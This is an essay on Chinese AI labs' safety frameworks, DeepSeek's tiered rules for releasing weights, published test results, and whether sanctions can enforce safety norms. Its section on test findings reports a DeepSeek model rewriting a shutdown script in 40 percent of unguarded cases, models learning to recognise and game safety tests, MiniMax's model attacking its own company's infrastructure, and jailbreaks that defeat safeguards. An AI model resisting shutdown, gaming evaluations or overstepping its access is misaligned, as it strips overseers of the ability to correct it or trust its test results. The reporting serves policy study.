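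Not every company that signed the Seoul commitments published a framework. METR's list of twelve companies with published frameworks, from December 2025, included Naver and G42 but not Zhipu, MiniMax or Mistral. Distance from the United States explains little about which companies published or when. Naver, which is South Korean, published its framework in June 2024, eight months before Meta did, and Mistral, which is French, still had none two years after signing.

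### A framework written in Shanghai and Beijing

Chinese developers also have a detailed domestic framework to draw on. Shanghai AI Laboratory, a research institute, and Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety, published the first version of their Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in July 2025 and have since released a second. The framework sets "red lines" for outcomes that developers should treat as unacceptable and "yellow lines" for early warnings that call for stronger precautions. A developer sorts each model into a green, yellow or red zone, which determines the precautions it needs.

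Many of the precautions for the yellow zone don't work for open-weight models because they require the developer to control access. Examples are checking customers' identities, filtering the model's inputs and outputs, and monitoring how people use it. Concordia AI and Zhipu (also called Z.AI) therefore wrote a companion document for open weights, *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026). It recommends judging a model by what a well-resourced group could get out of it after further training, so an ability that is tolerable in a closed model may be too dangerous in an open one. It also recommends suspending any release that crosses a red line.

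The laboratory has itself used the framework to test models. Concordia AI ran the biological and chemical tests for *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), and the 2026 update added 17 harder cyberattack scenarios. Zhipu's use of the companion document is harder to judge, because the document consists mostly of recommendations for developers in general. But Tse and colleagues report that Zhipu released its model GLM-5.3 in stages. Vetted security partners tested it first, other users then got access online, and Zhipu published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations.

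### DeepSeek's rules for releasing weights

DeepSeek used to put more of the responsibility on the people who used its models. In a paper quoted by tech360.tv, it advised developers who build services on open-source models to "adopt comparable risk control measures". On 3 December 2026 it published a policy that restricts its own releases. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* describes three tiers:

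- **L1:** The model is weaker than the strongest open-weight model. DeepSeek may publish the weights after its ordinary safety assessments.
- **L2:** The model matches or beats the strongest open-weight model but not the best closed ones. DeepSeek must also analyse how close it comes to the red lines, reduce the risks and get approval from an ethics committee.
- **L3:** The model matches or beats the best closed models. DeepSeek may publish the weights only if a written assessment finds a sufficient safety margin below the red lines.

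DeepSeek's policy rates a model separately for cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. A model's overall benchmark rank does not decide its tier, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026). DeepSeek also has to test the model without the filters used in its online service, since people who download the weights won't have them. The policy draws on the red lines from the Shanghai framework, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026).

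The tiers depend on what rivals have released. Suppose the best open-weight model scores 50 on a hacking test, the best closed model scores 80, and DeepSeek's new model scores 60. The new model is in L2 and needs the committee's approval. If a rival then publishes the weights of a model that scores 65, DeepSeek's model drops to L1 and no longer needs approval, although its hacking ability hasn't changed.

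Tse and colleagues give the usual argument for this kind of rule, which is that a release adds little risk if it only repeats what people can already get cheaply. But they warn that small increases can add up. Ten releases that each improve on the last by 5 percent raise hacking ability by 63 percent in total. One careless developer could therefore loosen DeepSeek's rules, much as a careless rival could free OpenAI or Anthropic from some of their promises.

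The table compares these documents on points that *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) identifies as typical of safety frameworks.

| | American frameworks | China's 2024 pledge, as AGORA summarises it | DeepSeek's policy | Concordia AI and Zhipu's framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe risks | Biological weapons and hacking, among others | None listed | Cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, manipulation, loss of control | Misuse and accidents |
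| Limits | Levels of ability, such as OpenAI's "Critical" | None listed | Red lines and comparisons with rivals | Red lines, with more caution for open weights |
| Tests before release | Yes | Yes | Yes, without online filters | Yes, including attempts to remove safeguards |
| Holding back | Varies, and often depends on rivals | None listed | No open weights if the safety margin is too small | No release if a model crosses a red line |
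| Oversight | Mostly internal | Internal safety teams | Internal committee, with outside experts if needed | Internal governance and public disclosure |

DeepSeek's tiers govern the release of models, not their training. American labs have recently shown restraint earlier. OpenAI paused some training, and Anthropic postponed training its next generation of models from November to January, according to Liu (2026) in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, an article for the Chinese business news outlet Yicai. Liu doubts whether companies will strictly follow their own rules when safety conflicts with profit. DeepSeek has kept some discretion, because it relies on expert judgement rather than fixed numerical limits and has not promised to publish its full analyses.

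The other Chinese developers' records vary. Moonshot filtered hacking material out of Kimi K3.1 Pro's training data. Ma (2026) reports in *Chinese AI firms strengthen security measures, including delaying release of parameters* that MiniMax restricted some abilities in the public version of its M4 model and planned to offer them only to selected research institutions in China. MiniMax said that in tests M4 had broken modern cryptographic schemes and attacked the company's own infrastructure. This is a remarkable disclosure, though Ma's article appeared in the Global Times, a state newspaper that presented the disclosure as a sign of Chinese responsibility. Alibaba signed the domestic pledge, but there is less public evidence that it has held anything back.

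### What tests have found

Chinese developers look much less careful when judged by what they publish. SemiAnalysis, a research firm in California, reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies released between 2021 and September 2026. Only 31 had a published safety result for that specific model, and only nine of those had one by release day, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026).

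This count probably makes the gap look larger than it is. Small models and minor variants count as much as flagship ones, and there is no matching count for American companies. The firms may also have tested models privately. *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (2026), by SCSP, an American think tank concerned with technological competition, reports that DeepSeek did this for severe risks without publishing the results. If so, DeepSeek kept the norm of testing but not of reporting, as xAI apparently did with Grok 4.

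A state think tank, CAICT, tested 15 models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu in 2025. It rated nine medium risk and only four lower. But the newsletter *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* notes that most of CAICT's reported results are anonymous. Customers cannot avoid a careless company if they don't know which one it is.

Concordia AI published a much more open test in November 2026. Its *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) tested DeepSeek's model with and without guardrails and compared it with Zhipu's GLM 5.3, Moonshot's Kimi K3 and OpenAI's GPT 5.6 Sol. DeepSeek's model was less capable than the best open and closed models in all five risk areas. It could help people find and exploit software flaws but could not carry out a complete attack on a live target by itself.

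The model's behaviour was less reassuring. In 40 percent of the relevant test cases without guardrails, it rewrote a script that would have shut it down, compared with 12 percent with guardrails. Attempts to get around its safeguards lowered its safety scores by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100. Guardrails improved its resistance to such attacks by 18 to 47 points.

These results show a weakness in DeepSeek's tiers, which depend on a model's ability. Concordia AI points out that a less capable model is not necessarily safer to release. A model that is less capable than the best open-weight model in every area would be in L1, so DeepSeek could publish its weights without the committee's approval, although the ordinary safety assessments might still catch dangerous behaviour.

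DeepSeek paid Concordia AI for the test, though they agreed on the fee in advance and DeepSeek could not change or veto the findings. Concordia AI also wrote its open-weight framework with Zhipu, whose model was one of the comparisons. It therefore has working relationships with two of the four companies whose models it compared, though this does not show that the results are wrong.

CAISI, part of the US Department of Commerce, found a much larger gap in a September 2025 test. When it used a common technique for getting models to ignore their safety training, DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94 percent of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American reference models. The Department of Commerce also administers export controls against China. The models in that test are now well out of date.

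Chinese and American models are both getting better at recognising tests. Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests*, reports that within a few months Chinese models went from almost never noticing they were being tested to nearly matching American models. Concordia AI often saw this awareness in its shutdown test, so the figures of 40 and 12 percent may not show what the model would do in ordinary use.

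A low refusal rate is evidence of weak safeguards, but it does not show that a developer rejects the norms. The developer may have spent less on safety training or may rely on filters in its online service. A model can also refuse nearly every harmful request even if its developer never tested it for dangerous abilities.

However, Chinese developers have strong reasons to control what their models write. SCSP argues that they worry more about breaking the rules on politically sensitive content, which could endanger their business, than about future catastrophes. Weak safeguards against hacking may therefore partly reflect their priorities. A developer shows restraint more clearly when it gives something up to reduce a danger, as Zhipu did by delaying the release of GLM-5.3's weights.

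### Can foreigners punish a Chinese lab?

The US government and American AI companies already penalise Chinese labs for reasons that have little to do with how carefully the labs test their models. The government began restricting sales of advanced chips to China in October 2022. OpenAI blocked access to its models from China in 2024, and in 2025 Anthropic extended its own ban to companies abroad with majority Chinese ownership. Such penalties may be unable to deter a Chinese lab from breaking a safety norm, because the lab faces them whether or not it follows the norm.

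The worked example shows that this is largely right. Suppose a ruler forbids the trader to deal with two of the five partners because of the trader's nationality. An honest trader then earns 3 a period instead of 5, so a boycott by the other three partners would cost the trader only 27, which is less than the 30 gained by keeping the consignment. The ban weakens the partners' threat because it leaves the trader with less business to lose by cheating.

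But the three remaining partners can still deter a fraud worth up to 27. The ruler could also lift the ban for traders with a good record and restore it after a breach. An honest trader would then earn 5 a period again, and the threat would return to 45. A penalty imposed for other reasons can therefore deter misconduct if good conduct can lift it.

Chip controls currently give labs no incentive to adopt safety norms, because they depend on where a lab is. DeepSeek, for example, gets no more chips for adopting a safety policy. The controls may still make the world safer by slowing the development of dangerous models, but they would work equally well against a lab with no norms.

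The controls also encourage Chinese labs to find substitutes. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026) examines how China is working around limits on computing power. Every substitute weakens future threats. If the banned trader could earn 1 a period at home after a boycott, the threat would fall from 27 to 18.

Exclusion from industry bodies has a similar problem, because it can only punish companies that already belong. None of the six companies that agreed to hire outside auditors under the White House accord is Chinese. The Seoul list includes Chinese companies, so its organisers could threaten to remove one. But the UK government's page records no changes since February 2025, so they do not seem to have removed even Mistral.

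Mistral's case also shows that leverage over a lab is not enough to ensure that norms are enforced. As a French lab, Mistral can buy American chips and sell to American and European customers, so foreigners could do it serious harm by withdrawing that access. Yet nobody seems to have penalized it for not having a safety framework.

Foreign customers could put some pressure on DeepSeek to disclose more. ChinaTechNews notes that organisations subject to the European Union's AI Act may have to test downloaded weights themselves before using them for high-risk purposes, partly because DeepSeek hasn't promised to publish its full analyses. But people can use the weights without paying, so DeepSeek may lose little revenue if some of them leave. Investors at home may matter more. In September, *DeepSeek Ships V4.1-Flash, Enflame Goes Public, and Anthropic's New Accusation* (Peng, 2026) reported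 that DeepSeek was preparing to list its shares in Shanghai and that a funding round reportedly valued it at about $74 billion.

### Training on a rival's answers

American labs also accuse Chinese labs of breaking an exchange norm by training models on the answers of American models. This practice, called distillation, can give a developer some of a rival's abilities at a much lower cost. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude. OpenAI had made a similar complaint about DeepSeek a year earlier.

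The victim can punish distillation by closing the accounts, but this doesn't work very well, probably because losing one does little harm. The accounts averaged fewer than 700 exchanges each, and whoever ran them could open more, as an online seller with a bad record can. Anthropic had also already barred Chinese companies from using Claude, so it had no legitimate access left to withdraw from them.

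Chinese developers and American labs may not agree that distillation is wrong. American labs forbid it in their terms of service, but they trained their own models on huge amounts of other people's writing, often without permission. They also have a commercial interest in stopping distillation, and Anthropic has cited it as a reason for chip controls.

Distillation mainly harms the lab whose model is copied, so a developer that does it may still be careful about dangerous abilities. It becomes a safety problem too if the copy learns to hack as well as the original but lacks its safeguards. The dispute over distillation could also make safety norms harder to enforce, because a Chinese lab that hears complaints about both copying and safety from the same American rival may dismiss both as attempts to hold back a competitor.

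### Would each country police its own labs?

Foreigners would have less need to sanction another country's labs if that country disciplined them itself, as ethnic groups discipline their own members in Fearon and Laitin's theory. China's government has the power to do this and a reason to, because a dangerous open-weight model could be used against Chinese hospitals as easily as foreign ones. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reports that Chinese policymakers have been preparing for some of the risks that worry researchers at Anthropic.

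But the government often means something else by safety. The Chinese word *anquan* covers both safety and security, and SCSP argues that officials' most immediate concern is whether AI weakens the Communist Party's control over information. The minister of state security began an essay on AI risks with political security. *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) describes a state-led safety benchmark that addresses concerns such as data leaks and false answers. The internet regulator's latest governance framework does recognise loss of control and biological risks, but SCSP thinks the officials and researchers who focus on such dangers have much less influence than the security and industrial ministries.

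AI labs in China and the United States have so far done little to punish domestic peers that break norms. China's AI Industry Alliance has continued to organise pledges, including one on AI agents that 13 companies signed, according to *AI Safety in China #26*, but there is no public sign that it has expelled or named a company for breaking a pledge. American labs do criticise each other by name, but their criticism over Grok 4 seems to have done xAI little harm.

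Neither the Chinese nor the American government wants to slow AI development either. When Anthropic's chief executive proposed a worldwide limit on its pace in September 2026, China's foreign ministry called this "fearmongering". An analyst quoted in The News International's *Does China agree with US AI safety fears?* (2026) said China was "definitely not receptive" to a pause shaped by American firms. President Trump also opposed limits. SCSP reports that the two governments still agreed later that month to hold regular talks on AI, with the next due by November, and to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents.

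Researchers have closer contacts than their governments do. In 2026 Concordia AI helped run workshops on open-weight models in Paris and Shanghai, working with the American research organisation FAR.AI on the Shanghai one. The European AI Office chose Concordia AI as one of 20 organisations to discuss what independent evaluators should be required to do. China launched its counterpart to an AI safety institute in early 2025, though the Carnegie Endowment (2025) thought the government backed it mainly to gain a role in international discussions.

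These contacts could help with a problem that also affects American promises. Anthropic's promise to match careful competitors applies only if it has strong evidence of their care. DeepSeek plans to keep written records of its safety margins but has not promised to publish them in full. So even if DeepSeek were very careful, Anthropic might not have the evidence that would oblige it to match that care. An evaluator that both companies trusted could check DeepSeek's records without making them public.
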